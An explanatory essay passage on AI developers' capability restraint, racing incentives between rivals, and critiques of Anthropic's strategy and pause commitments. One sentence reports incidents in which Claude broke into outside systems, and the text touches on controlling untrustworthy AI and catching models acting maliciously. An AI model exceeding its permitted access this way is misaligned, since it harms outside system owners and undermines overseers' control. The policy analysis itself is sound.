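A developer may use a safety test and still do nothing about the result. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain this problem. The *safety range* is the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the *capability frontier* is the highest level the developer has reached. Technical safety research raises the safety range, and capability research raises the frontier. Risk evaluation estimates both, so the developer can tell when the frontier is about to pass the safety range. The developer then needs *capability restraint*, the ability to stop or redirect development until the safety range catches up.

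A developer without restraint will build its next model even after learning that it is unsafe. Risk evaluation then "loses much of its value", according to the paper. This affects a large part of safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of AI progress, and audits for hidden goals. Methods for using untrustworthy AI safely also depend on restraint eventually, because they work only up to a certain level of capability. Catching a model acting maliciously is of little use to a company that would lose too much by switching it off.

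The invented test for biological weapons shows how much depends on this. Its expected benefit of 0.005 points assumed a 50 percent chance that the developer would act on a warning. If that chance is *p*, then:

expected benefit = 0.005 × (p ÷ 0.5) = 0.01p points

The test causes only 0.0005 points of harm, so it is worthwhile if the developer is more than 5 percent likely to act on a warning. If the developer also trained on the test's tasks, the harm would rise to 0.01 points, as in the earlier example. The test would then break even if the developer were certain to act, and would do net harm otherwise.

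But developers can show restraint without stopping development. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have added safeguards to models because of test results. A warning can also help create restraint if it persuades legislators or the public. Both are good reasons to keep testing, but the second depends on people outside the company, who may respond slowly or never see the results.

*Against racing to AGI* also sets out why restraint is hard for one competitor alone. It is about countries, but companies face a similar choice. The numbers rank the outcomes from worst (0) to best (4) and have no other meaning:

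| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for each | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

Two rival developers both do better if they both hold back than if they both race. But each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. The paper lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, but racing is still the higher-scoring choice for each developer.

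Its argument against racing is instead that the rival's choice isn't fixed, and that the winner may gain less than it hopes because a decisive lead is hard to win and keep. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, while agreements and deterrence can make it less likely. The paper leaves open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. It mentions that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but sets this possibility aside. If extinction is that much worse, the score for a mutual race could be below 0, in which case holding back would be better even against a rival who races.

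### The case for Anthropic's strategy

These questions about single projects also apply to Anthropic as a whole, because it develops some of the most capable AI in the world and justifies this partly by the expected safety benefits.

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his October reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine ways he thought Anthropic's conduct contradicted its stated concerns. Amodei says that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He gives examples that he says lost Anthropic money or political favour. The company supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and put strict limits on what its models will say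 about biology.

There is some evidence that developers follow their rivals' safety practices. OpenAI published a policy linking tests to safeguards three months after Anthropic did, although this doesn't show that OpenAI copied the idea. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long anonymous critique, says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

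A leading company could also use its lead to make AI safer. Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause, but in *Against SURA* he considers what should happen if nobody can arrange one. In his plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would pause together while they were ahead of everyone else. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, using AI on the brink of superintelligence to help, and release their own system just before a less careful company could overtake them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues.

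The title's abbreviation stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander disagrees that a careful company must stop at once even if others will carry on, because stopping would leave it with no lead to use. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

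### The case against it

CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have much of a lead to use for safety work. The critique describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing there for alignment research, and then completing an intelligence explosion in the hope of taking some decisive action that makes the world safe. CA23 expects the lead at that point to be less than a month.

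A rough calculation shows why the length of the lead matters. Suppose competition from Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by 90 days. (The figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a careful estimate.) At 0.005 points a day, this adds 0.45 points of risk. If Anthropic used a 30-day lead to pause, it would have to lower the risk by 0.015 points a day to make up for this, three times the usual 0.005. With a six-month lead, 0.0025 points a day would be enough.

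A day at that stage may well be worth three days now, because thousands of AI researchers could be working on alignment. A short lead therefore weakens the case for Anthropic but doesn't refute it. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from better laws and rivals' improved practices.

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about three months before he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), an open letter he last updated on 1 December. He accepts that the company's founders were sincere. But he argues that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so almost any compromise on safety can look worthwhile to them if the alternative is falling behind.

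Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh says Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies a better model to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

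Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusted them, the harder it would be to justify its own speed on safety grounds. He says he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. His account is useful evidence of how people inside the company think, but he is only one person, and he doesn't estimate how many days Anthropic has taken off the arrival date. He gives the company a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, including delaying pretraining and moving many capability researchers to safety. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

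In November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a harsher statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The organisers also point to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers tests and safeguards. The 2023 policy committed the company to pause under certain conditions even if nobody else did, but version 3, from February 2026, removed that commitment.

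Amodei had already defended the change in his reply to Calvin, saying the company needed the flexibility. He described Anthropic's spending on chips and computing power as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He also accepted that the company could have handled some things better. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a configuration error for incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

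The argument about careful and reckless companies partly supports Amodei's defence, because a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise and people could reasonably have counted it as part of the company's safety benefit. The capability gains since then have already happened, while one of the benefits meant to justify them now depends on what rivals do.

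A company that says it can't stop alone could still do more to help everyone stop together. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's work on laws and agreements matters more than its work on its own models.

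### What would make a promise credible?

An assessor can multiply a promised benefit by the chance that the company will deliver it. If Anthropic has only a one-in-three chance of both having a 30-day lead and spending it on safety, each day of the pause has to lower the risk by 0.045 points, nine times the usual value, to make up for the 90 days of acceleration.

Anthropic has given a good test for such promises, which is that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). Anthropic was writing about an industry-wide pause, but the same three questions apply to its own plans. Its 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research has a clear start and end, but Anthropic decides which models count. Its pause on the general release of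 new frontier models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, will last until safeguards keep up, and Anthropic also decides when that is. If a developer planned to give up its lead at the right moment, people under enormous pressure to continue would answer all three questions.

Dates and numbers let outsiders see when a company has broken a promise, but don't make the company keep it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The promise was unusually specific, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a news report that the company never delivered the computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

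Outside auditors can at least establish the facts. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It reported that Anthropic was speeding up just as Amodei was calling for a slowdown, an unflattering finding for the company. But Anthropic had invited METR to do the assessment, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication. An audit would be stronger if the company could not refuse it and if a second group could see the evidence withheld from the public.

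Of these measures, only binding rules also reach reckless companies. They can be laws or agreements between companies or countries, but checking that everyone obeys is difficult. Anthropic points out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations also quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Laws can also be too weak. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

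Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. On 22 November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which companies normally guard closely, and proposed using this measure to set limits. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, but Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, warned that the measure is easy to game. Zarkesh agrees that it is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, and suspects that each company will favour whichever measure suits its position. He thinks any agreement will leave some judgement calls, so the companies will need to trust one another to follow its spirit.

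Until such rules exist, a company could make a firm but conditional promise. Anthropic could commit to pausing at a stated level of capability if named rivals do the same. An outside group would decide whether each company had reached that level and was keeping to the pause. This would answer the objection that a company that pauses alone only helps reckless developers. Rivals would also have a reason to sign, since each would know that pausing would not leave it behind.
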